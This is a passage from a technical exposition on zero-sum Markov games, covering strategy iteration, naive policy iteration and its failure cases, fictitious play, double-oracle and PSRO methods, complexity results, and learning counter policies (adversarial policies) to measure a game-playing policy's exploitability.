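Further training may not reveal the weakness. In the turn-based version of the running game, only Min chooses at A, which has value 4. We again let Min *swerve* from A to a state D for no reward, but now only Max acts at D. Max can *block*, which gives a reward of 10, or *pass*, which gives 0, and either action ends the game.

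Suppose training starts with an estimate of 10 for both actions at D. Swerving then appears to give Max ½ × 10 = 5, more than the 4 Max gets if Min plays right, so the learned Min never swerves. The equation for Q holds at A and C, and Max gets the predicted 4 against the learned Min. But if Max breaks the tie at D by passing, Max gets 0 against an opponent who swerves.

The error survives training because it favours Max. Min avoids D only because Max seems strong there. If the estimates at D had started at 0, swerving would have looked attractive to Min, and training would have tested Max's play at D. Self-play is therefore least likely to correct errors that overrate a player's position.

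### Protecting a policy against a list of opponents

Anderson and colleagues give a partial remedy. Call a policy *greedy* if it always picks an action that is best according to Q for the player to move. Give each player a list of policies that includes the greedy one, and suppose that

- no pair of policies from the two lists ever takes the game out of some set of states;
- the equation for Q holds in every state of this set, for every action.

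Then each player's greedy policy earns at least its Q-value against every policy on the opponent's list. Without discounting, the sum of the values must also converge absolutely, as in the test for a saddle point.

This follows from the identity for one-step gains. When Max plays the greedy policy and Min plays any policy on the list, play stays inside the set, where no action of Min has a value below V(s). Each of Max's one-step gains is therefore at least zero, and so is their sum. The argument uses the equation only for states and actions that come up in such games, so a player can have this protection after exploring very little of the game.

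To meet the conditions, Anderson and colleagues choose the training games with the lists in mind, which they call *opponent-informed exploration*. Training rotates among three kinds of game:

- both players use their current greedy policies;
- Max's greedy policy plays a policy from Min's list;
- Min's greedy policy plays a policy from Max's list.

After each game, the algorithm updates Q for every move in it. Training can stop only when no new states are being visited and Q has stopped changing. In a game without chance, each update can overwrite the old entry, so it is easy to see when Q has settled. If the game involves chance, the stopping rule has to allow for small remaining changes in Q.

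In the example, adding one Min policy that swerves to the list is enough. If Max passes at D, the estimate for passing drops to 0, and Max blocks from then on. Min now actually loses 5 by swerving, and Max's policy guarantees 4. The listed opponent can play badly, as long as it brings the game to states that the learned policies avoid.

### The Atlatl experiment

In the Atlatl test described earlier, Anderson and colleagues first trained without the 16 hand-written opponents. They used *tempered exploration*, which picks each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ). Play is uniformly random at β = 0 and nearly greedy when β is large. They trained with several values of β at once.

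Only the red policy then fell short of its Q-value. The blue policy did at least as well as its Q-value against all 16 opponents, although nothing in its training ensured this. So incomplete exploration doesn't always leave a weakness that simple opponents can find, but the researchers could not tell from Q alone which side had one.

Opponent-informed exploration protected both sides after about 500,000 episodes. Each episode, including its updates, took around 2.5 milliseconds on a laptop processor, so the whole run took roughly 20 minutes.

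The researchers also combined the two kinds of exploration. They eventually had to switch off the tempered part, because random moves would otherwise keep adding states until training had covered the whole game. The combined method kept the protection and gave rewards closer to the unprotected Q-values. In the runs of 2 and 4 million episodes, the protected policies were still more conservative, partly because training had focused on the listed opponents. For red, though, the unprotected Q-value is a poor benchmark, because the unprotected policy did not achieve that value against every opponent.

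The final test used the same 16 opponents as training, so it confirms only that, in a game this large, the method works as the theorem predicts. Anderson and colleagues also note that another policy might protect better against these opponents.

An algorithm can compute the opponents during training instead of drawing them from a fixed list. Jin, Liu and Yu (2021), in *The Power of Exploiter*, train a main player alongside an *exploiter*, which is trained only to find the main player's weaknesses. Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, apply a similar idea to games whose transition probabilities may also shift against Max. In their method, one player switches to an approximate best response to the other in a small share of episodes.

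In their main test, the estimated distance from equilibrium was about 0.007 with these episodes and 0.064 without them, although the runs without them varied widely. The version without them had the higher average return, 0.288 against 0.239, so the return did not reveal that it was further from equilibrium. The two versions may also have differed in another setting, in which case the best responses explain only part of the gap.

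### What a fixed set of data has to cover

Sometimes we can't choose the training games and have only records of past play. For an MDP, it is enough for the data to cover the states and actions of an optimal policy. A learner can assume the worst about everything else without underestimating the optimal policy's value.

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, show that covering an equilibrium is not enough in a game. Their counterexample consists of two matrix games that differ in one entry:

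| | Game 1: left | Game 1: right | Game 2: left | Game 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **up** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **down** | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

In game 1 the equilibrium is (up, left), with value 0.25. In game 2 it is (down, right), with value 0.75. Suppose the data contain every pair of actions except (down, left). The data then cover the equilibrium of both games, but no amount of such data is enough to tell which game the players are in. Any pair of policies an algorithm returns therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.25 in one of the two games.

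If Max assumes the worst, Max treats (down, left) as worth 0 and plays up, which guarantees 0.25 in both games. This is safe, but in game 2 Max could have had 0.5 more. The same problem arises if Max moves first and Min sees the move, so it doesn't depend on mixed strategies.

Cui and Du prove that the data must cover *unilateral deviations*, meaning every pair of policies in which at least one player follows the equilibrium. No weaker condition is enough in general. With this coverage, an algorithm that estimates pessimistically for each player separately gets as close to equilibrium as desired, given enough data. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the condition to games learned from human feedback.

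The deviations have to include bad ones, as Freihaut and colleagues show for a learner who imitates equilibrium players without seeing any rewards. In their three-state game, Min first chooses between a state where nothing more happens, worth 0 to Max, and a state where the players face a matrix game worth 1 to Max. An equilibrium Min always chooses the first, so the records contain no examples of how Max should play the matrix game. The imitator has to guess how to play it, so Min can gain by entering it, even though doing so would be a mistake against the real equilibrium player.

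The learner would benefit from querying the equilibrium player's actions in states of the learner's choosing, but not from more recordings of equilibrium play. To reach those states, Freihaut and colleagues use induced MDPs. They fix one player's equilibrium policy, reward the other player only for arriving in a particular state, and solve the resulting control problem, repeating this for each state and time step. With this method, the number of queries needed to get within ε of equilibrium is of order 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁸ for the best earlier method.

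## Computing an equilibrium by repeated counter policies

Solving the MDP that μ induces yields a counter policy for Min and a value for every state. Max can use these values to find a policy with a better guarantee. *Strategy iteration* alternates between solving the MDP and improving Max's policy until Max has an equilibrium policy. Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp published an algorithm of this kind in 1966 for a somewhat different class of games. Hansen and colleagues credit the version for discounted games to later work by Rao and coauthors.

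### Strategy iteration

Max starts with any stationary policy μ. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute a counter policy of Min to μ.
2. Compute the value of the pair, which is V_μ, the guarantee of μ.
3. In each state, solve the matrix game with entries r(s,a,b) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a,b) V_μ(s'). Max's optimal mixes form the new μ.

In the running game, let Max start by playing up with probability 3/4 at A and returning at C. As we saw, Min's counter action is right, and the guarantee is 1 at A and 3/2 at C. The entry for (up, left) at A is therefore 3 + ½ × 3/2 = 3.75, and the entry for (down, right) is 4. Max's optimal mix in this matrix plays up with probability 4/7.75 = 16/31. Two rounds give:

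| Round | Probability of up at A | Min's counter action | Guarantee at A | Guarantee at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.75 | right | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.516 | right | 60/31 ≈ 1.935 | 1.968 |
| 2 | 0.501 | right | 988/495 ≈ 1.996 | 1.998 |

The guarantee rises towards the game value of 2 but never reaches it. As long as C is worth less than 2, the entry for (up, left) is below 4, so Max plays up slightly too often and Min can exploit this by playing right.

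### Why the guarantee never falls

Let H be the half Bellman operator for the old policy μ, H' the one for the new policy μ', and T the Shapley operator. The proof has two steps.

1. V_μ is the fixed point of H, so HV_μ = V_μ. HV_μ(s) is what μ secures in the matrix game at s, and TV_μ(s) is what the best mix secures there. Since μ' uses the best mix, H'V_μ = TV_μ ≥ HV_μ = V_μ.
2. H' is monotone, so applying it again and again gives functions that never decrease. They converge to V_μ', the guarantee of μ'. Therefore V_μ' ≥ TV_μ ≥ V_μ in every state.

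If the guarantee stays the same in every state, then TV_μ = V_μ, so V_μ is the game value and μ' is an equilibrium policy. Otherwise the guarantee rises in at least one state. The first step depends on Min playing a counter policy, because the value of μ against any other policy need not be a fixed point of H.

The second step also implies a minimum rate of convergence. Since V_μ' lies between TV_μ and V*, one round gets at least as close to V* as one sweep of value iteration starting from V_μ, as in Howard's method.

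Max can bound the remaining error without knowing V*. If TV_μ exceeds V_μ by at most δ in every state, then V* exceeds V_μ by at most δ/(1 − γ). After the first round above, δ is about 0.060, so V*(A) is at most 1.935 + 0.121 = 2.056.

In a turn-based game Max needs only deterministic policies, so the method stops at an exact equilibrium for the same reason that Howard's method stops. Take the turn-based version of the running game, where Min chooses at A and Max chooses at C. Suppose Max starts by stopping at C. Min counters with left, which makes A worth 3.5. Returning from C is then worth 1 + ½ × 3.5 = 2.75, while stopping is worth 1, so Max switches to returning. Min now counters with right, which makes A worth 4 and C worth 3. Max still prefers returning to stopping, so the method stops.

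### Comparison with value iteration

Shapley's value iteration applies T without computing a counter policy. Starting from zero in the simultaneous-move game, it gives estimates at A of 12/7 (about 1.714), 28/15 (about 1.867) and 220/111 (about 1.982).

One round of strategy iteration has the same effect here as two sweeps of value iteration. Because Min's counter action ends the game, evaluating the pair of policies only updates the value of C to 1 + ½V(A), which value iteration does in its first sweep. The second sweep then solves the same matrix at A that strategy iteration solves. Near the solution, one round of strategy iteration reduces the error at A by a factor of about 16, as do two sweeps of value iteration.

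Strategy iteration has a larger advantage over value iteration when play lasts longer, because one evaluation accounts for the entire future. With γ = 0.99, value iteration may need hundreds of sweeps before a distant reward affects the value of the starting state. But each round of strategy iteration requires solving a whole MDP, which may itself take many iterations.

### Leaving out the counter policy

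In 1969, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a method, now known as *naive policy iteration*, that takes less computation because it doesn't require solving an MDP. Each iteration evaluates the current pair of policies by solving one system of linear equations, builds the matrices from the resulting value, and updates both players to their optimal mixed strategies for those matrices.

This works very well in the running game. Suppose Max again plays up with probability 3/4 and returns at C, and Min always plays right. The first evaluation gives the same values as before, 1 and 3/2, so both players now put probability 16/31 on their first action. The value of this pair at A is 1796/897, or about 2.002, and one more round brings it within about 10⁻⁸ of 2. But the pair's value can be higher than what Max's policy guarantees, which is only 1.935 after the first round.

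The speed comes from *Newton's method*, which solves V = TV by replacing T with its tangent at the current V, solving the resulting linear equations and repeating. Holding both players' optimal mixes fixed gives this tangent, so solving the linear equations means evaluating the pair. If T is smooth near the solution and the starting point is close enough, the number of correct digits roughly doubles each round.

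Newton's method can also overshoot. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games*, cite a 1978 proof by van der Wal that naive policy iteration does not always converge. A game with a single state and γ = 3/4 is enough to make it fail:

| | Min picks left | Min picks right |
|---|---|---|
| **Max picks up** | pays 3, play continues | pays 6, play continues with probability 1/3 |
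| **Max picks down** | pays 2, play continues | pays 1, play continues |

If continuing is worth v, the matrix is [[3 + ¾v, 6 + ¼v], [2 + ¾v, 1 + ¾v]]. Naive policy iteration from v = 0 goes as follows:

1. The matrix is [[3,6],[2,1]], with a saddle point at (up, left). Playing this pair forever is worth 3/(1 − ¾) = 12.
2. With v = 12 the matrix is [[12,9],[11,10]], with a saddle point at (down, right). That pair is worth 1/(1 − ¾) = 4.
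3. With v = 4 the matrix is [[6,7],[5,4]], with a saddle point at (up, left) again, which is worth 12.

The values alternate between 12 and 4 forever. The equilibrium is (up, right), with value 6/(1 − ¼) = 8, and the method never evaluates that pair.

In an MDP the same procedure is Howard's policy iteration, which always converges. For a minimising player, the Bellman operator is a minimum of linear functions, so every tangent lies on or above it and the values approach the solution from above. The Shapley operator combines a maximum with a minimum, so it can be concave in some places and convex in others. In this example its slope is ¾ below v = 6, ¼ between 6 and 10, and ¾ above 10. The tangents from the two outer parts overshoot the solution in opposite directions.

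Strategy iteration solves this game. If Max starts with down, Min counters with right and holds Max to 4. Max then switches to up, Min again counters with right, and Max is guaranteed 8.

### Repairs to the naive method

One remedy is to take shorter steps. In the example, moving halfway from 12 to 4, or from 4 to 12, gives the correct value of 8. Filar and Tolwinski published a modification of this kind in 1991, with a proof of convergence. Winnicki and Srikant report that Pérolat and colleagues found a gap in the proof in 2016. The proof assumes that the sum of squares of the Bellman residual TV − V is a smooth function of V, but it generally is not, because T has a kink wherever a player's optimal actions change, as at v = 6 and v = 10 above.

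Dimitri Bertsekas proposed another modification in 2021 that does converge but has to store more numbers than the original method. Winnicki and Srikant also point out that nobody had extended it to games where a few parameters replace the table of values.

Their own fix is *lookahead*. The algorithm applies T several times to the current values, then chooses new policies by solving the matrix games built from the result. In the example, two applications turn 12 into 10 and then 8.5, and turn 4 into 6 and then 7.5. Both 8.5 and 7.5 lie in the middle region, where the saddle point is (up, right), so the next evaluation gives exactly 8.

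To see why enough lookahead always works, let e be the largest error of V and apply T to it h times, which gives U with an error of at most γʰe. Let V' be the value of the pair of policies chosen from U, and e' its largest error. TU has an error of at most γʰ⁺¹e. Under this pair, one step followed by U is worth TU, and one step followed by V' is worth V'. The two therefore differ by at most γ times the distance between V' and U, which is at most γ(e' + γʰe). Adding the two errors gives e' ≤ γe' + 2γʰ⁺¹e, so

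e' ≤ 2γʰ⁺¹e / (1 − γ)

The error shrinks in every round once 2γʰ⁺¹ is less than 1 − γ. For γ = 3/4, seven applications of T are enough in any game, although the example needs only two. For γ = 0.99, satisfying this bound takes 527 applications.

The bound shows that the method converges, but not that it is faster than value iteration. Applying T the same number of times without evaluating any pair has a better guarantee, because evaluation can increase the error. The case for evaluating pairs is practical. Winnicki and Srikant cite van der Wal's finding that value iteration is slower in practice than the naive method, and programs for backgammon, chess and Go already use lookahead.

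They also allow a partial evaluation, in which the players follow the new pair for m steps and then receive the old estimate as a final reward. With m = 1 and no lookahead this is value iteration, and as m grows it approaches naive policy iteration. For games whose rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features, the amount of computation lookahead needs depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. Lagoudakis and Parr had earlier adapted the naive method to approximate Q-functions, but without lookahead, so their version can fail to converge even when the values are exact.

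### Why alternating best responses can cycle

A simpler idea is for the players to take turns computing counter policies to each other. In *matching pennies*, each player shows heads or tails, and Max wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If Max shows heads, Min's best response is tails. Max then switches to tails, Min switches to heads, and Max returns to heads. The players repeat this cycle forever and never reach the equilibrium, in which each plays heads and tails with equal probability.

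Repeated replies also cycle in the running game. If Max always plays up, Min replies with right. Max then replies with down, Min with left, and Max with up again. After these four replies, Max earns 0, 4, 0 and 14/3 from A, respectively. None of these is close to the game value of 2.

Each reply is best against the opponent's latest policy but does not account for the opponent's next reply. Strategy iteration avoids the cycle because Max uses only the value of Min's counter policy, not the policy itself, and solves matrix games in which Min can still choose any action. In matching pennies, this gives the even mix in one round.

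### Fictitious play

In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the averages converge to equilibrium mixes in every finite zero-sum matrix game.

The actions still cycle. In matching pennies, suppose both players start with heads and choose heads whenever there is a tie. After ten rounds, Min has shown each side five times, while Max has shown heads three times and tails seven times. If Max mixed heads and tails in those proportions, it would still lose an average of 0.4 per round to a counter policy. But as the history grows, the averages take longer to tip from one side to the other, and their swings shrink.

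In a game with states, the method can give the wrong value if it is applied to a matrix with one row or column for each deterministic stationary policy. This is because choosing a policy at random once is different from choosing an action at random on every visit to a state. Suppose that in the running game each player draws a deterministic policy before play starts and then sticks to it. Max always returns at C, so the payoffs from A are 14/3 for (up, left), 4 for (down, right) and 0 otherwise. The value of this matrix is 28/13, or about 2.154, which is more than the value of the game.

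Max's optimal mix in this matrix draws "always up" with probability 6/13. But Min can do better than either column by playing left first and right on any return to A. Play returns to A only if Max drew "always up", so playing right then gives Max nothing. Against this reply Max earns only 3.5 × 6/13, or about 1.615. When Max has drawn a policy at random, Min no longer faces an MDP on the original states, so Min's best response may need memory. Fictitious play avoids this problem if it is used only to solve the matrix game in each state, inside value iteration or strategy iteration.

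### The double-oracle method

Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced the *double-oracle method* in 2003 for matrix games with too many rows and columns to list. Each player keeps a short list of policies. One round works as follows:

1. Solve the matrix game in which the players may use only the policies on their lists.
2. For each player, compute a best response in the *full* game to the opponent's optimal mix.
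3. If a response earns more than the player's current mix, add it to that player's list. If neither does, stop.

An *oracle* here is any procedure that computes the best response. In matching pennies, suppose both lists start with only heads. Min's best response to heads is tails, so we add tails to Min's list. Min now always plays tails, so Max's best response is tails, and we add it to Max's list. Both lists now contain both actions, so the solution is the even mix, and the method stops.

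The method cannot cycle because the lists only grow. When Max considers returning to heads, Min's reply of tails is still on Min's list. Each round also bounds the game value from above and below, since Max's best response earns at least that value and Min's best response holds Max to at most that value. The players can therefore stop when the two bounds are close enough. In the worst case the lists grow to include every policy, so the method is useful mainly when a few policies are enough to support an equilibrium. In a game with states, the responses must allow for memory, for the reason given above.

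Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) in 2017. PSRO replaces the exact best response with one learned by reinforcement learning, and estimates the entries of the small matrix by simulating games between the listed policies. The opponent's past policies can be weighted in different ways when training the next response. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives the alternating procedure that cycles in matching pennies. Equal weights give a form of fictitious play, and weights from an equilibrium of the small matrix game give the double-oracle method.

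### How many rounds strategy iteration needs

Suppose a turn-based game has n states and the two players have m actions in total. Hansen and colleagues proved that strategy iteration stops after a number of rounds of order

m/(1−γ) × log(n/(1−γ))

This is the same order as their bound for Howard's method in an MDP. Computing the counter policy in each round takes strongly polynomial time when γ is fixed, so the whole algorithm does too. It was the first such algorithm for these games. The best earlier bounds were Littman's, which also depended on the number of digits in the input, and Ludwig's *subexponential* bound for a randomised algorithm, which grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial.

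Ye's proof for MDPs used linear programming, but nobody knew a compact linear program for turn-based games. The difficulty shows up in the turn-based version of the running game. Its constraints would be

- V(A) ≤ 3 + ½V(C) and V(A) ≤ 4, because Min chooses at A;
- V(C) ≥ 1 and V(C) ≥ 1 + ½V(A), because Max chooses at C.

The program should raise V(A) and lower V(C), and maximising V(A) − V(C) gives the correct values, 4 and 3. But maximising V(A) − 3V(C) gives 0 and 1, because this reduces 3V(C) by 6 and V(A) by only 4. Any positive weights give the right answer in an MDP, but in a game the right weights depend on the solution. Hansen and colleagues therefore replaced the quantities from linear programming with ones defined directly from the game and its counter policies.

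This bound, like those for Howard's method, grows without limit as γ approaches 1. If γ is part of the input, a few more digits of γ can make 1/(1 − γ) exponentially larger. Hansen and colleagues cite examples by Oliver Friedmann and John Fearnley showing that strategy iteration can take exponentially many rounds, both in this case and without discounting. The binary counter of Zhong and Ye is another example, since strategy iteration becomes Howard's method when only one player has a choice.

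Such examples rarely come up in practice. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) explain this for turn-based games without chance in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*. An adversary chooses the game, the discount factor and the rewards, and then every reward changes by a small independent random amount. Their variants of strategy iteration run in expected polynomial time, however close γ is to 1. Earlier work covered only a restricted class of games and proved only that the running time is polynomial with high probability, which is a weaker result because rare slow cases could still make the average exponential.

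The explanation does not extend to games with chance. Asadi and colleagues cite a proof that policy iteration can take more than polynomial time on MDPs even after such random changes to the rewards.

### Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists

The exponential examples rule out only one algorithm. It was a famous open problem for decades whether any algorithm could solve turn-based stochastic games in polynomial time when γ is part of the input.

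Counter policies show why researchers had reason to hope for a polynomial-time algorithm. A policy for Max that guarantees at least c from a state proves that the state's value is at least c, and anyone can check the guarantee in polynomial time by solving the induced MDP. A good policy for Min proves in the same way that the value is at most c. The question "is the value at least c?" is therefore in both NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly, and coNP, the corresponding class for "no" answers. *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (2026) compares this to linear programming before 1979, when Leonid Khachiyan showed that the ellipsoid method solves it in polynomial time.

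The problem was solved in 2026. Most of the new algorithms look for the fixed point of the Shapley operator directly. Value iteration does this too, but its number of sweeps grows with 1/(1 − γ), and the aim was a running time that grows only with the logarithm of that quantity, and therefore with its number of digits. *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2026) credits earlier work with the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for simple stochastic games. These are turn-based games of chance in which Max tries to reach a target state, and they are as hard as turn-based discounted games in general.

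In October two *quasipolynomial* algorithms appeared. OpenAI's takes about 2 to the power c(log L)² steps for an input of L bits, where c is a constant. If L is 1,000 and c is 1, that is about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for a fully exponential algorithm. It was part of a release of 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems, according to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026). The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of part of the release, lists it with similar algorithms for related games.

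*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) gives the other quasipolynomial algorithm, which works for any contraction in the largest-error norm, even one that does not come from a game. The algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point and shrinks every side by one eighth in each round. It decides which end of a side to move by repeatedly solving problems with half as many coordinates and taking a majority vote. It solves turn-based games exactly and approximates the values of simultaneous-move games.

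Soleymani and Farina pointed out that turn-based stochastic games would be solvable in polynomial time if an algorithm could approximate such a fixed point in time polynomial in the number of coordinates, the number of correct digits and log 1/(1 − γ). Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) give such an algorithm in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, adapting a construction from OpenAI's November paper on linear programming. In his post of 28 November, Kalai lists a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information (the turn-based ones) among the new results.

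So the answer is yes, even when γ is part of the input. If the data are rational, the exact values of a turn-based game are fractions of bounded length, so they can be recovered from a close enough approximation. The values of a simultaneous-move game can be irrational, so the algorithm computes them to any desired number of digits, in time polynomial in that number.

These algorithms are not yet a practical replacement for strategy iteration. In the construction that Lu and colleagues use, the bound on the number of queries grows like the 60th power of the number of coordinates. With only two coordinates, that power is 2⁶⁰, which is more than 10¹⁸.

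### Halving the gap between two guarantees

Lu and colleagues also prove a stronger result for turn-based discounted games without chance, which their algorithm solves in strongly polynomial time whatever the discount factor.

It returns to the idea of repeated counter policies, but now for both players. The algorithm keeps a policy for each player and computes a counter policy to each. The counter policy to Max's policy gives a lower bound L on the game value, and the counter policy to Min's policy gives an upper bound U. Let W be the largest gap between them over all states. Each round then does the following:

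1. Take the midpoint y between L and U.
2. Solve an auxiliary game for a correction u to the midpoint. The correction may not exceed W/4 in either direction, and future corrections are not discounted.
3. Form a new lower bound, y + u − W/4, and a new upper bound, y + u + W/4.
4. Switch Max's action wherever the new lower bound is higher than L, and Min's action wherever the new upper bound is lower than U.

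The new policies guarantee at least these bounds, and neither player's guarantee gets worse in any state. Since the new bounds are W/2 apart, the largest gap halves in every round, even when γ is very close to 1. Strategy iteration is only guaranteed to shrink the error by a factor of γ.

The gap could pass through many sizes before reaching zero, so halving it is not enough by itself. In a game without chance, however, any two deterministic policies lead play into a cycle, so each value is a sum of a limited number of discounted rewards. Lu and colleagues use this to show that all possible nonzero gaps fall into polynomially many size ranges, and that the halving passes through each range in polynomially many rounds. After the last range, the gap must be zero, so both policies are optimal.

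If the game has random states, the method removes them one at a time, replacing each with an end state of unknown value and finding the value that makes the original equation hold. The number of operations is polynomial in the game's size for any fixed number of random states, but the exponent roughly doubles with each one. The method therefore does not give a strongly polynomial algorithm for games in which the number of random states can grow with the size of the game.

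## Learning a counter policy from play and measuring exploitability

The methods so far compute a counter policy from the rules of the game and the probabilities μ(a|s). Min often has neither. The game may be available only as a simulator, and Max's policy may be a neural network that returns a move for each position. Min can still learn a counter policy by playing many games against Max, as long as Max's policy stays fixed.

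### Q-learning against a fixed opponent

The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze Max's policy, so that Max does not learn from the games.
2. Treat Max as part of the environment. Min sees the state, acts, and then sees the reward and the next state.
3. Run a learning algorithm for MDPs on this experience.
4. Freeze the policy that Min has learned and measure its average result in new games.

*Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, is a simple choice for step 3. Min keeps an estimate Q(s,b) for each state s and each of Min's own actions b. After playing b in s, Min sees a reward r and a next state s', and updates the estimate:

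Q(s,b) ← (1 − α) Q(s,b) + α [ r + γ × minimum over b' of Q(s',b') ]

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. Littman notes that the estimates converge to the correct values if Min tries every action in every state infinitely often and α shrinks slowly enough.

Max's action does not appear in the update. Max plays a with probability μ(a|s), so over many visits the samples give each of Max's actions the right weight. Each sample contains both the reward and the next state, so Min cannot make the programming mistake described earlier of averaging one but not the other.

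In the running game, Min learns against a Max who plays up with probability 3/4 at A and returns at C. Once the estimates have settled, playing left at A averages about 2.81, because the sample is 3 + ½ × 3/2 = 3.75 when Max plays up and 0 when Max plays down. Playing right averages 1, so Min learns to play right, as policy iteration also found.

Min has to explore to get there. Suppose all estimates start at 8 and Min always picks the action with the lowest estimate, starting with left. No sample for left can exceed 3 + ½ × 8 = 7, so its estimate drops below 8 and stays there. Min therefore always plays left, and the estimate for right remains at 8. This gives Min a value of 42/13, or about 3.23, instead of 1. Occasionally choosing a random action prevents this.

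If Min knows the rules and can see Max's actions, it may be quicker to estimate μ directly. After seeing Max play up in 75 of 100 visits to A, Min knows the probability that Max plays up there to within about 9 percentage points. Right is the counter action whenever that probability exceeds 8/15, whatever Max does at C, so 100 visits are enough to identify the counter action.

Max's policy doesn't have to be fixed from the start. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues) analyses a form of Q-learning in which a player sees only the state and their own rewards and actions. It converges to a best response if the opponent's policy converges to a fixed one. If both players use it, they converge to an equilibrium.

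### Access, starting states and training budget

Papers on this subject usually call the fixed player the *victim* and the learner the *adversary*. The adversary's chances of winning depend on how much it can find out about the victim. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gave the adversary *black-box* access, so it could play against the victim but not inspect its internals. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) gave it *gray-box* access, so it could run the victim's neural network on any position but not read the network's weights.

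Gray-box access is useful when the adversary searches ahead. An ordinary Go program searches as if the opponent will reply as the program itself would, which is wrong when the opponent has a weakness the program doesn't share. Wang and colleagues' adversary instead uses the victim's network to predict the reply. Simulating the victim's own search as well would be more accurate, but it would multiply the computation by the size of that search, so they left it out of their main attacks.

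The starting states determine which weaknesses the adversary can find. If every game starts from the same position, training may rarely reach some states where the victim plays badly. Starting some games from mid-game positions gives better coverage, but it can also turn up weaknesses in states that no opponent can force from a normal start, and these don't matter. The final test should therefore use the real game's starting states.

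A new adversary may lose every game against a strong victim and so get no indication of which moves are better. Wang and colleagues used a *curriculum* to avoid this. Their adversary first played early versions of the victim that the developers had published, moving to a stronger version whenever its win rate passed a threshold. After reaching the final version, it played against victims that searched more and more positions before each move.

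The training budget also affects how to interpret a win, because an adversary trained with more computing power than the victim might win by becoming a better player in general. Researchers therefore report the adversary's budget as a share of the victim's. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victims' 680 million or more.

Training is random, so one run may fail where another succeeds. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries per victim from different random seeds and kept the best. This is a sensible way to look for a best response, but the score used to pick the best adversary overstates its true win rate on average. Suppose ten adversaries each win exactly half their games in the long run, and each plays 100 test games. The best of the ten will show a win rate of about 58% on average, by luck alone. Retesting the chosen adversary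 on a fresh set of games removes this bias.

A win rate near one half, measured over n fresh games, is accurate to within about 1/√n, or 10 percentage points for 100 games and 3 for 1,000.

### How many samples learning takes

For a finite game there are guarantees on how much experience is enough. Let the game have n states, let each player have k actions in a state, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Finding a policy within ε of optimal in an MDP takes on the order of

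nk / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better in general. This is also the cost of learning a counter policy to a fixed opponent, because the opponent's actions don't add to the number of cases that the learner has to try.

With 1,000 states, ten actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a billion samples before constants and logarithms. With γ = 0.99 it gives a trillion. The exponent on 1/(1−γ) is three rather than four because the value of the next state cannot be highly uncertain at every step of the same game. A simpler calculation without this limit gives the fourth power, since values can be as large as 1/(1−γ) and errors in estimating them add up over about 1/(1−γ) steps.

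Sidford and colleagues find an equilibrium of a turn-based game with about as many samples as it takes to find a counter policy, even though strategy iteration has to solve many MDPs.

That result doesn't carry over to simultaneous moves. A turn-based game is a special case of a simultaneous-move game, so an algorithm for the first may not work for the second. *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zhang, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) studies the simplest approach, which samples every pair of actions equally often, estimates all the transition probabilities and solves the estimated game. The number of samples it needs grows with the number of pairs of actions. The paper also proves a lower bound on the number of samples that grows only with the two players' total number of actions.

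| Task | Order of samples, as a multiple of 1/((1−γ)³ε²) | With k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Counter policy to a fixed opponent | nk | 100n |
| Equilibrium, turn-based | nk | 100n |
| Equilibrium, simultaneous moves: lower bound | 2nk | 200n |
| Equilibrium, simultaneous moves: sampling every pair | nk² | 10,000n |

Zhang and colleagues show that an algorithm that collects its samples before learning the rewards cannot avoid needing the number of samples in the last row. An algorithm that knows the rewards can concentrate its samples on the actions that matter. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) does this for games that last H steps. Its algorithm uses on the order of H⁴ × 2nk/ε² samples, which matches the lower bound for such games. The exponent of H is four instead of three because the transition probabilities may differ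 at each step, so there are H times as many to learn.

All these results assume a simulator that can start from any state with any actions. In ordinary play, the learner has to reach a state before learning about it. When only recorded games are available, Yan and colleagues prove a bound proportional to 2nk times a factor that measures how poorly the records cover the unilateral deviations discussed earlier.

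The bounds also grow with the number of states, so they are useless for a game like Go, which has about 10¹⁷² states. In such a game, the adversary has to use a neural network that generalises from the positions it was trained on, and it is not guaranteed to find a best response.

### What a learned counter policy proves

Let ν be any policy that Min has learned. The guarantee of μ is at most V(s; μ, ν), so

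exploitability of μ at s ≥ V*(s) − V(s; μ, ν)

A learned counter policy gives a *lower bound* on exploitability. A successful attack proves that the victim's weakness is at least as large as the measured gain, apart from sampling error in the test games, but a failed attack may only mean that the adversary learned badly.

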